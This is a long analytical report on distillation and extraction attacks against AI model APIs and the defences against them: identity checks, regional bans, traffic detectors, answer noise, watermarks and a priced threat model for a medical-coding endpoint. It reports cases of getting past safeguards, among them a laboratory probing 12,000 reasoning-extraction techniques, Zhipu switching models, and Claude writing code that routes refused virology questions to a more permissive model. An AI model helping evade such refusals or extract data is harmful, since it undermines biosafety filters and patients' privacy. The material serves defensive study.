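OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API in April 2025. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025) reports that a customer needs a government-issued ID from a supported country, and that each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The 90-day rule limits how quickly a copier can replace closed accounts. Suppose a copier wants to keep 1,000 verified organisations running and OpenAI closes each one after 30 days. The copier would need 3,000 verifications in 90 days, and so 3,000 people with suitable documents.

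Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the scheme a "baby step". She pointed out that it verifies an organisation but not each person who uses its account, and that criminals can take over a machine whose owner has already logged in. She recommended also monitoring how each account behaves. Her criticism is fair, but breaking into a verified company takes an attacker more effort than filling in a form.

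Anthropic's identity checks require an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic rejects scans, screenshots and digital IDs, so someone trying to copy the model has to find a person who will hold a real passport up to a camera and can't just download a picture of one. An outside company, Persona, carries out the checks, which Anthropic says usually take less than five minutes.

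It is less clear who has to take the check. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a company spokesperson said it was for a small group of flagged users, who could use it to appeal instead of losing their accounts. Anthropic's help page says customers may also be asked to take it when they use certain capabilities or during routine checks. In September, Anthropic said it could require verification after signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail.

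Using the ID check as an appeal is a good way to handle mistakes. Suppose a provider has a million honest users and wrongly flags 1% of them. If it bans everyone it flagged, 10,000 people lose their accounts. If it asks them for ID instead and 95% comply, 500 lose their accounts and the others spend about five minutes each, or about 790 hours in total. The 500 still matter, because they may be people who can't get documents or who have good reason not to send a face scan to a private company.

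These checks may leave out the customers who matter most for copying. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that the privacy policy behind them, which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers the Free, Pro and Max plans for individuals but not Team, Enterprise or API customers. Anthropic may check businesses in other ways, but if those checks are weaker, a copier would register a shell company and use the API.

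Techzine also reports that in June 2026, the US government barred foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Without identity checks, Anthropic had no quick way to tell who was foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Little evidence so far shows that verification reduces copying. According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week over distillation, and that the pace rose markedly in the summer of 2026. So copiers could still get accounts in bulk more than a year after OpenAI introduced verification. But many of those accounts may never have been verified, and the rise may reflect better detection as well as more copying. The figures would be more useful if OpenAI reported how many of these accounts it had verified.

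### Regional bans

A regional ban is easier to announce than to enforce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes the version of Anthropic's ban that took effect on 12 November. It bars people and businesses in unsupported areas, including China, from using Claude, along with overseas companies controlled from those areas. The ownership rule is meant for subsidiaries, but a company can hide who owns it, as MiniMax allegedly did with its reseller.

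A case from May 2026 shows how quickly a determined user can return. The platform for virologists mentioned earlier sent its traffic through the United States to get around Anthropic's regional ban. Anthropic banned its accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new names to develop the platform. The virologists continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no record of their prompts.

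The ban probably still has some effect, because a large Chinese company can't openly sign a contract, get technical support or build a product that depends on Claude. Companies with the most to lose from unreliable access may decide Claude isn't worth the trouble. But a laboratory that needs answers for a few months of training can tolerate interruptions, so a regional ban is a poor defence against distillation.

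Much of what the ban prevents is harmless. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts and judged most of them to be ordinary civilian science. A ban also risks excluding people who don't live in the banned country. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. EconoTimes found reports of accounts being closed after people showed Chinese passports, while others kept their access. If nationality caused the closures, Anthropic went further than its rule, which concerns location and ownership.

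### Approved access to the strongest models

Providers now also reserve some models or functions for approved customers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives security researchers capabilities that ordinary accounts don't have. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI checks individual applicants' government ID and considers other signals, such as the security of their devices. Since 1 September 2026, members have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Those who don't can still use ChatGPT but lose the extra capabilities.

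The passkey matters because an approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. A criminal can trick someone into typing a password on a fake website, but can't easily copy a passkey, because its secret never leaves the device. Malware on a computer where the researcher is logged in may still be able to misuse the open session, which is the weakness Litan described.

Approved access can also reduce the harm from mistaken blocks, because approved defenders could have more lenient filters while everyone else kept the strict ones. A provider that treats every customer alike has to choose one level of strictness for both criminals and defenders. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, it warned that the model's safeguards might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that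 a person using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, may get a chance to review a flagged action, but that a task running through the API stops. A false alarm could therefore leave a business's overnight job unfinished.

Anthropic argues that approved access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities. Its filters blocked requests about making dangerous viruses more transmissible but let through most of the work in two projects on redesigning toxins. The same designs might lead to a painkiller or a poison, so a filter that processes only the text can't reliably detect the researcher's intent. Providers therefore have good reason to ask about a customer's employer and purpose as well as their name, since a scientist in a weapons programme could pass an identity check with a genuine passport.

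The evidence on copying is encouraging but limited. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use, although seven Chinese laboratories targeted its generally available models. The restriction may have deterred the laboratories. They may also have found Opus good enough and much easier to reach, as the cheapest-route argument would predict. In that case, copiers would become more interested in the restricted models as the gap between them and the public models grew.

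Google and Microsoft both offer administrative controls that let business customers decide which employees may use an AI service, according to IT Brew. These controls help a customer protect its own account, but they wouldn't stop a customer that is itself copying the model. Google responded to the attacks described earlier mostly by changing functions, such as by limiting logit bias and fine-tuning settings, and these changes apply to every customer.

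### How attackers have moved

The clearest reported case of attackers switching models is Zhipu's move away from Claude Fable. Zhipu's researchers wanted to copy models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, so they turned public lists of vulnerabilities into practice challenges for a model to solve. According to Anthropic, when Fable's cyber safeguards interfered, the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's best model.

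Most of the copying went to the other laboratory's model, and Zhipu used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers, so this wasn't mainly a move from one Claude model to another. The case isn't a before-and-after test either, since Anthropic doesn't say that it strengthened Fable's safeguards during the campaign. Still, it supports the cheapest-route argument well, because the employees gave weaker safeguards as their reason for switching. It also shows that a provider can protect its own model without stopping a copier from getting the same skill elsewhere. If several companies' models are good enough, the price of copying the skill depends on the least protected one.

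When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool and didn't have to change its method. Replacing the banned accounts at $4 each would have cost about $20,000, or 0.2% of the $9.7 million that Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost under the earlier assumptions. Banning accounts in bulk was worth doing, but it couldn't make much difference unless Anthropic also banned the second pool.

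Copiers have also searched systematically for weak points. One laboratory sent Anthropic more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger attack. At 6.4 cents per exchange, the search would have cost about $770, or less than a tenth of a cent per request when spread over a million later requests. A safeguard that stops 99% of techniques may therefore give little protection if an attacker can cheaply find the remaining 1% and use them until the provider notices.

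Some workarounds leave the attacker worse off. In another case, a researcher outside the United States used Claude for several weeks in work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked such requests on its better models, so the researcher used the older Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help. The company is judging its own safeguards, but its estimate is plausible because those models can't do expert-level biology. The filters didn't end the misuse, but they seem to have reduced what the researcher got from it.

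The developer of the virologists' platform found a better substitute in another company's more permissive model, and set the platform to send it the biology questions that Claude would refuse. An automated test failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this setup. If the other model was about as capable, Anthropic's filter hardly hindered the virologists once the code was written.

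The evidence that copiers moved from their own accounts to using resellers and buying logs is less direct. Anthropic's reports show laboratories using all three routes, but don't show any one laboratory switching from one to another. Resellers were already in use by February 2026, when Anthropic described how they replaced each banned account with a new one. Anthropic says that the resellers emerged to get around its access restrictions and that this created a market in saved conversations. If so, the regional ban helped produce the logs that laboratories can now buy. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that such purchases are hard to prevent when the original users had legitimate accounts.

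These cases probably make access controls look less effective than they are. A provider notices an attacker who comes back through a new route, but not one who gives up or switches to an open model. It also misses an attacker who switches to bought logs, though, and that makes controls look more effective. A provider could get better evidence by applying a control to randomly chosen accounts and measuring how much suspected copying continued with and without it. It would have to put each network of accounts entirely in one group, because a copier with accounts in both could use the unrestricted ones.

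Even controls that stopped all copying would leave a rival with other ways to catch up. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, argued in written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that several other factors matter at least as much to Chinese companies' progress as distillation does, including the talent of their own engineers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, says that governments should ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they impose new restrictions. A model's owner can also ask how much its own controls would slow a rival. If a rival would be only a month slower without the model's answers, the control is worth a month of protected sales, minus any losses it causes honest customers.

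### The cost to auditors and researchers

Access controls also restrict the people who look for faults in a model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send requests and read answers will miss serious problems. With the weights and gradients, an auditor can use stronger attacks, examine how the model reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to see whether its refusals hide dangerous abilities. The researchers also want auditors to see documents about how the developer trained and tested the model, which no API provides.

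For example, an auditor with only a text endpoint would have missed that extra safety training made Ehghaghi's Qwen model easier to attack with gradients. Limits on the number of queries can hide problems too. Ahmed and colleagues needed 5,179 attempts to get GPT-4.1 to start reciting a book, so an auditor limited to a few hundred would probably have reported that the model was safe.

One answer is to give approved researchers accounts with higher limits and extra outputs, and to promise not to ban them for testing. But copiers could apply for the same accounts, and any such exception can become their next cheapest route. Anthropic has already had to tighten verification for the education, security research and start-up programmes that fraudsters exploited.

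Providers can limit that danger by granting only the access each test needs. A researcher checking whether a model was trained on certain texts needs logprobs but not logit bias. At 500 requests per passage, 20,000 requests would be enough to test 40 passages. Without logit bias, the researcher could not run the final-layer attack, and 20,000 ordinary answers would be a small training set for a leading developer. Providers need to take more care with an auditor studying hidden reasoning, since even 10,000 full traces can help train a small model.

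For deeper audits, Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors white-box access without letting them take the weights. Auditors could send test programs to the provider's computers and receive only the results, or work in a secure room on the provider's premises. Contracts could make them liable for leaks, much as they do for financial auditors. This would cost more than opening an API account, but a provider might need to do it for only a few auditors.

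The provider would still choose the auditors, and could favour those who are unlikely to embarrass it. A regulator or an independent body could choose them instead. Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors state in every report what access they had, so that readers don't mistake a few weeks of sending prompts for a full examination. This would take almost no effort and would be worthwhile even if providers changed none of their controls.

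## Detecting extraction and reducing the value of what is taken

When copiers get past the access controls, the provider has to recognise them by what they send. A single request is rarely enough to identify them. "Write a function that sorts these invoices by date" could come from an accountant or from a laboratory collecting programming examples, and some copiers send text that honest people wrote, taken from public collections of prompts or from their own customers' questions. The difference shows only across many requests. A laboratory might ask 50,000 programming questions spread evenly over many languages and hardly ever follow one up. Detectors therefore analyse a window of traffic, meaning a batch of requests from one account, a group of accounts or the whole endpoint.

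### Comparing a window with ordinary traffic

Detectors of this kind go back to PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues presented in 2019 for image classifiers. It checks whether the distances between a user's requests follow the bell curve that normal use produces. Liu, Guo and Dong tested PRADA on text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (2026). It flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance.

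Their own detector uses a small language model to turn each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. A function then scores the similarity of any two requests, from near 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. The detector compares the new window with a batch of past requests by calculating the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the past batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

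Suppose past requests have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. The requests in the window average 0.50 because they keep to a few subjects, and the average similarity between the two groups is 0.25. The score is the sum of the two within-group averages minus twice the between-group average, or 0.50 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. For an ordinary window, all three averages would be about 0.30, so the score would be about zero. The provider can set the alarm threshold without examples of attacks by comparing many pairs of past batches and taking the score that 95% of them stay below.

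The researchers tested 14 pairings of copying requests with ordinary ones. The copying requests came from four published attacks and included medical questions and text derived from Wikipedia. The ordinary ones included film reviews, news and real chatbot conversations. Each window held 1,500 requests, and the table gives the percentage of windows that each method flagged.

| Share of the window that is copying | MMD | Distance from typical requests | PRADA, adapted to this test |
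|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 7.3 |
| 5% | 59.0 | 70.5 | 18.9 |
| 10% | 93.7 | 83.2 | 25.4 |
| 25% | 100.0 | 91.9 | 58.2 |
| All | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.8 |

The detector works much better on larger windows of requests. In a test on five of the pairings, with copying at 10% of the traffic, it caught 4.8% of windows of 100 requests and 93.6% of windows of 1,500. If a copier sent 100 requests from each of 15 accounts, with only 10 of each 100 for copying, the provider would probably miss any one account but would probably catch all 15 if it pooled their requests.

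An attacker who knows about the detector can choose requests that look more ordinary. The researchers tested two ways to do this against a classifier of film reviews. When copying made up 5% of the traffic, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one method and 78% with the other, but at 10% or more it stayed at 100%. The copies' accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might do better by paraphrasing. A laboratory that forwards its own customers' questions has less to disguise, because the detector reads only the text of the requests.

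The false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 0.3% in a real service. In each test, the honest windows came from the same collection as the reference traffic, so the detector compared film reviews with film reviews. A real provider's customers vary, and a law firm that sends only contracts would look odd next to average traffic. The reference traffic also has to be free of copying requests. When they made up 5% of it, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows, because honest traffic no longer matched the reference. A provider that has had many copiers among its customers therefore can't simply use last year's traffic as its reference.

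### Why most alerts are wrong

Few customers try to copy the model, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's one million accounts are malicious, and its detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would raise 950 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts would be correct. Even if it caught every malicious account and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the honest ones, only 25% of its alerts would be correct.

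Linking accounts can improve detection considerably. Suppose the 1,000 malicious accounts run in 50 groups of 20, and the accounts in each group share a payment card or start and stop work at the same times. Another 5,000 groups of 20 honest accounts also share something, such as an employer's card. The provider now acts only when the detector flags at least three accounts in a group.

| What the provider acts on | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
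|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged account | 950 accounts | 9,990 accounts | 9% |
| Three flagged accounts in a group | 50 groups | 5 groups | 91% |
| The same, if 1% of honest groups run a job that resembles copying | 50 groups | 55 groups | 48% |

The second row applies if false alarms on honest accounts are independent, which makes three in one group very unlikely. But colleagues who share a card may also use the same software, and the detector would then flag them all together, as in the third row. A provider should therefore find out what a group is doing before acting against it.

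Copiers can use virtual cards to avoid sharing a payment card across accounts, as Alibaba's first pool of accounts did. Timing may be harder to hide. When Anthropic banned the accounts it reported in February, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. A new account that takes up the same work soon after a ban is therefore a good lead. But resellers mix copying with other customers' requests, so a group of linked accounts may also serve people who only wanted cheap access.

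### Adding noise to the scores

A provider can make its answers less useful for training instead of closing a suspicious account. Wang and colleagues designed Caliber for endpoints that return scores. Caliber adds random noise with mean zero and variance σ² to each logit before the server calculates the probabilities. In the earlier example, the logit for "blue" was 1 higher than the logit for "grey". If σ is 1, the noise puts "grey" ahead 24% of the time. If the gap were 5, this would almost never happen.

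The same noise can therefore ruin one model's answers and barely affect another's. Caliber measures the noise relative to S, the model's typical gap between its two highest logits:

v = σ² / S²

It then fits a curve that relates v to the model's accuracy, so the provider can choose the accuracy a flagged account gets. Across eight language models, the actual accuracy missed the target by 1.4% on average.

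To measure the effect on a copier, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target. The copier sent it 12,042 multiple-choice questions and trained three smaller Qwen models on the scores. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on other questions.

| Model | Before copying | No noise | Mild noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, as a flagged customer sees it | – | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.2 | 53.1 |
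| Student, 0.5 billion parameters | 44.1 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 59.0 | 62.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| Student, 3 billion | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 |

No noise setting in this test hurt the copier much while hurting a wrongly flagged customer only a little. Strong noise erased everything the two larger students had gained from copying, but the students ended only 3.5 to 4.9 percentage points lower than they would have without noise. A wrongly flagged customer would lose 18.9 points. With mild noise, the customer would lose 3.8 points and the largest student would lose nothing.

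The copier can also ask each question several times and average the scores, which tends to cancel the noise. In a test with images, a student trained on one noisy reply per image reached 50.0%. With 16 replies per image it reached 60.4%, almost the same as without the defence, but the copier had to send 16 times as many requests. A provider can prevent this by making the noise depend on the input, so that repeating a question returns the same noisy scores. The student then reached only 50.3% with 16 replies. To average out this noise, the copier would have to send slightly different versions of each question.

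Caliber's main weakness is that it was tested on multiple-choice scores and images, while most of the reported campaigns collected text. If noise changed one token in a hundred, a 3,000-token answer would contain 30 changed tokens, any of which might break a program or a proof. Wang and colleagues leave free-form text to future work.

### Changing the text or charging for each answer in computation

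Antidistillation sampling is a defence for text. The provider uses the gradients of its own small student model to estimate how much each possible next token would harm a student trained on it, then raises the logits of the more harmful tokens. If the adjustment added 1 to the logit of "grey", its probability would rise from 0.245 to 0.468, making it as likely as "blue". The text still reads naturally, but honest customers get the second-best word more often. The copier's student may also react differently from the provider's. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can then undo much of what such defences achieve.

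Proof of work makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, such as finding a number that, when hashed with the request, gives a code beginning with several zeros. If the puzzle took one second on one processor core, a million requests would need 278 hours of computing, or about $14 at an assumed five cents an hour. The puzzle would have to take about 77 minutes to double the 6.4-cent cost of an exchange.

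Proof of work therefore suits free or very cheap endpoints. On a paid endpoint, raising the price would deter copiers just as well and bring in money. A provider could reserve hard puzzles for suspicious accounts, but would then depend on its detector again.

### The agencies' three recommendations

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers look for suspicious accounts and behaviour, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share what they find with other developers, cloud platforms and aggregators.

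Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs that the agencies suggest, including round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and coordinated behaviour across accounts. These signs are sensible, but a legitimate customer's agents may also run all night, so false alarms remain a problem.

Sharing information about suspected copying helps when a copier divides its requests among five companies and none of them sees enough to be sure it is copying. Sharing could also spread mistakes, if one company's false alarm led all five to close a customer's accounts.

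The advice to alter answers is more controversial. Providers could vary the style, limit the depth of the reasoning, reach the correct answer by a different route, or send the requests to a weaker model without saying so. The appeal is that a banned copier knows at once that the provider has noticed and can replace the account for a few dollars, while a copier who doesn't notice the changes keeps paying for poor training data and supplying evidence.

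It is unclear how sure the provider should be before it degrades its answers. The advisory's summary refers to suspected attempts, while Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese...*, says the advice applies to "high-confidence" malicious requests. According to Help Net Security, providers could secretly send suspected copiers to a weaker model and secretly alter the answers they give to confirmed ones.

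The difference matters because of the base rates. In the earlier example, acting on every alert would give worse answers to 950 malicious accounts and 9,990 honest ones. The honest customers would pay full price for these answers and might rely on them without knowing that anything had changed. Wang and colleagues argue that providers can flag accounts more aggressively if the penalty is milder than a ban, but this would give worse answers to even more honest customers. They also say that providers should keep degraded answers out of safety-critical uses and give flagged customers a way to appeal, though customers can't appeal a change that the provider hides from them.

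The agencies say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. This protects only the researchers the provider knows about. Someone testing a model from an ordinary account may send thousands of strange requests, be mistaken for someone copying the model, and publish results about the wrong model.

Copiers are also more likely than honest customers to notice when a provider lowers accuracy, because few honest customers would think of testing for it. The agencies say that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A simple check is to include questions with known answers. If the provider cut accuracy from 72.0% to 53.1%, as Caliber's strongest setting did, 100 such questions, costing $6.40 at 6.4 cents each, would give the copier about a 99% chance of noticing. If accuracy fell only to 68.2%, the copier would need about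 900 questions, costing $58, for an 80% chance of noticing.

Changing the style of an answer while keeping it correct would pass the check, but may do the copier little harm. A copier might even welcome the variety, since one way of selecting training data, described earlier, begins by asking the teacher for several styles of reasoning. A provider should probably reserve secret changes for networks it has already identified from several kinds of evidence. If it only suspects a customer, it can require an identity check or lower its usage limit, which the customer can see and challenge.

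### Showing that a released model learned from another

When a rival releases a model, a provider may want to show that it was trained on answers from the provider's own model. One way is to watermark the answers, which the provider has to do before the copying starts. For each token, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two, and the server slightly favours one half. About 50% of the tokens in ordinary text come from the favoured half, and the share is higher in watermarked text. Wang and colleagues note that watermarks of this general kind can survive distillation, but that paraphrasing can erase them.

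Suppose 52% of 10,000 tokens from the rival's model come from the favoured half. That is 200 more than expected, or four times the typical random variation. A result like this would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests, so it would be strong evidence that the rival trained on watermarked text. It would not show that the rival collected the text through the API, because honest customers publish answers on the web, where the rival could have found them. A provider could use a separate key for each suspicious network, so that a match would point to particular accounts. However, if a copier had a cheaper model translate or tidy the answers, as the Shanghai researchers did, it might remove the watermark unintentionally.

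A fingerprint is a set of unusual answers that identify a model. The provider can look for questions on which its model makes a rare mistake, or plant false answers by giving a suspicious network of accounts invented details about obscure people. If a rival's model repeats 10 of 20 invented details, chance is not a credible explanation. The match shows that the provider's answers reached the rival's training data, but not how much they improved the rival's model. Planted answers would also mislead any honest customer in the network.

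Membership inference is another way to identify a student's teacher, used in work by Rawat and colleagues that Panfilov and colleagues cite. It requires token probabilities, which anyone can calculate for an open-weight model, and an earlier version of the student, which the developer may not have released.

### How closely Kimi K3 resembles Claude

An outsider can measure how closely one model resembles another without any preparation, but resemblance is weaker evidence. Panfilov and colleagues used reasoning traces they had recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to test whether open models had learned from such traces. In one test, they gave a model the first 1% of an Opus trace, which could be as uninformative as "This is a known", and let it write the rest of the reasoning and the answer. They measured how many words and short phrases the answer shared with Opus's answer to the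 same question. They compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, on 30 questions.

| Model and type of question | Overlap without the Opus opening | Overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3, other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling, science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling, other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

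Kimi K3's answers moved towards Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions, while Inkling's hardly changed. An opening from Inkling made no significant difference to Kimi K3's answers, so Kimi K3 doesn't simply imitate whatever it is given.

Other tests gave weaker results. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish Kimi K3's reasoning from Opus's on 90 mathematics and programming problems. Given one trace from each model, it identified which was which 99% of the time. When Kimi K3's reasoning started with a four-word opening from Opus, accuracy fell only to 97%. An opening from Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, lowered it to 96%, which suggests that the shift doesn't depend on Opus's own words. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu, shifted further towards Opus than Kimi K3 did, with the classifier's accuracy falling from 99% to 94%.

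The researchers also found no evidence that Kimi K3 had memorised the traces. The model would need about ten billion attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of Opus's reasoning exactly.

The researchers state that their analysis can't establish that distillation occurred. Kimi K3 and Opus may have learned from similar text, or Moonshot may have trained on web pages that contained Claude's answers. The tests with openings also can't support or refute the agencies' claim that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5, because the tests used no text from that model. An earlier version of Kimi K3 would make membership inference possible, but only Moonshot could supply that version.

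## A worked threat model for one endpoint

Suppose a small firm sells automatic medical coding, which turns a clinician's notes into the standard codes that American healthcare providers send to insurers to get paid. The firm took a public model with 70 billion weights, fine-tuned all of them on 200,000† notes from 20,000† patients, and now hosts the result. Customers pay 5 cents† per note. The API returns the codes as text with the top five logprobs at each position, and it doesn't accept a logit bias. Anyone can open an account without checks. A dagger marks each invented number, and any result calculated from one is no more reliable than the number itself.

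Real products of this kind exist. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) used eight GPUs to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic notes. On exact diagnosis codes, a score that combines precision and recall rose from 0.18 to 0.70. The test notes were also synthetic, so the model may do worse on real ones.

### Assets and attackers

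The firm has four things to protect: the coding skill it added to the public model, the patient records it trained on, the notes its customers send, and the accuracy of its codes. Three kinds of attacker seem plausible. A rival company wants a similar product. A private investigator, employer or former partner wants to know a particular patient's diagnosis. A dishonest clinic wants notes that produce better-paid codes.

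The public base model helps the rival. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) copied image classifiers built by adding a small set of trained weights to a public model. With 10,000 requests on one collection of photographs, a copy that started from the same public model reached 96.6% of the target's accuracy, compared with 76.1% for a copy that started from a different one. (The abstract links the 96.6% to different base models, but the results give it for the same one.) Text models may behave differently, but knowing the base probably helps there too.

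However, the rival could train the public model without using the endpoint, as Cook's team did. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised accuracy on German tumour diagnoses by about 40 percentage points for most of the open models tested. The rival therefore has a good alternative to using the endpoint.

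Parameter recovery is unlikely to succeed here. The final-layer attack needs a logit bias, and grey-box extraction works well only if the company left the public part of the model unchanged.

The clinic could use the public model as a surrogate, or use the logprobs to guide its changes to a note. *SoK* (2024), a survey of healthcare AI security, describes an attack that used small typos to make diagnosis coding less accurate. Typos are common in hurried notes, so they would not stand out. But the clinic needs particular wrong codes, and it can get those by exaggerating the patient's symptoms. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) points out that providers already upcode, meaning they choose codes to increase their payments.

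### What the model could reveal about a patient

The best evidence on data extraction comes from Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients, then asked it to write notes about particular patients, varying how much the attacker knew.

An attacker who knew only public facts, such as a patient's age, sex and occupation, could infer sensitive diagnoses from the model's outputs about as well as by guessing. When the attacker had details from an appointment reminder (the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the clinician and the practice), 95.9% of outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real notes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the outputs scored 0.91 for identifying abortions and 0.82 for HIV,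 but only 0.58 for depression. A comparison with similar patients outside the training set showed that much of this came from memorised records.

Of the memorised tokens, 36% were template text, such as lists of normal findings. Outputs that disclosed an abortion were right 98% of the time, but about half of the patients in that test had had an abortion. At the 7.7% rate in the training set, the same error rates would make such outputs right only about 80% of the time. The researchers tested a model that had no later training as an assistant. Such training might have made it less likely to recite notes, or more likely to answer questions about patients.

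The coding endpoint might leak in a simpler way, if an attacker sends a note that contains only the appointment details and sees which codes come back. A code for HIV, for example, would directly reveal the patient's diagnosis. Ronaghi's team didn't test a coding model, so the chance of success used below is a guess.

### Pricing the four attacks

By the earlier decision rule, an attack pays if its expected value, minus its cost and expected penalty, exceeds the gain from the best alternative. The last column gives the difference.

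| Attack and attacker | Access needed | Requests | Cost and expected penalty | Chance of success | Gain if it works | Best alternative | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, by a rival | Text | 50,000† | $105,000 | 60%† | $400,000† | $115,000 | $20,000 |
| Data extraction, by an investigator with appointment details | Text; logprobs help | 100† | $255 | 10% | $3,000† | $0† | $45 |
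| Gradient-based attack, by a clinic | Public base model and text; logprobs help | 2,000† | $15,500† | 30%† | $100,000† | $39,000† | −$24,500 |
| Parameter recovery, by a rival | Logprobs and logit bias | 100,000† | $65,000† | 0.1%† | $400,000† | $115,000 | −$179,600 |

Here is the arithmetic for the two attacks that pay.

| | Distillation | Data extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 60% of $400,000 = $240,000 | 10% of $3,000 = $300 |
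| Requests at 5 cents | −$2,500 | −$5 |
| Labour | Two engineers for two months† at $20,000† a month each: −$80,000 | Three hours† at $50†: −$150 |
| Computing | −$2,500† | None |
| Expected penalty | 5%† of $400,000†: −$20,000 | 1%† of $10,000†: −$100 |
| Best alternative | −$115,000 | $0 |
| Advantage | $20,000 | $45 |

The rival could instead spend three months† making and checking synthetic notes. That would cost $120,000 in labour and $5,000† in computing, for the same 60%† chance of a product worth $400,000, so the expected profit is $115,000. The investigator's 10% chance is a 50%† chance that the patient is in the training data multiplied by a 20%† chance that the model then reveals the diagnosis.

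Distillation ranks first, followed by data extraction, the gradient-based attack and parameter recovery. But it would lose its advantage over the synthetic notes if it worked 55% of the time instead of 60%.

### The firm's loss

An investigator who makes $45 could cost the firm millions. The table uses the average cost of a healthcare data breach, $6.64 million, from a yearly IBM study reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (2026). IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of an AI model inversion attack, which reconstructs private data from a model, at $6 million.

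| Attack | Attacker's advantage | Firm's loss if it works | Chance in a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | $45 | $6,640,000 | 5%† | $332,000 |
| Distillation | $20,000 | $300,000† | 30%† | $90,000 |
| Gradient-based attack | −$24,500 | $50,000† | 2%† | $1,000 |
| Parameter recovery | −$179,600 | $300,000† | 0.01%† | $30 |

The firm should therefore address data extraction first, although distillation offers the attacker far more money. The average breach cost may be too high an estimate for the exposure of one patient, since most reported breaches probably involve many records. If the chance of a leak is 5%, data extraction remains the top priority as long as a leak costs the firm more than $1.8 million. The firm's costs also exclude much of the harm to the patient, who might lose a job or face violence after a disclosure.

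The study is less useful for choosing controls, because all 602 organisations in it had suffered breaches. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) reports that 92% of those with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. If 92% of unbreached organisations also lacked them, the figure would be no evidence of whether the controls work.

### Three controls for $60,000

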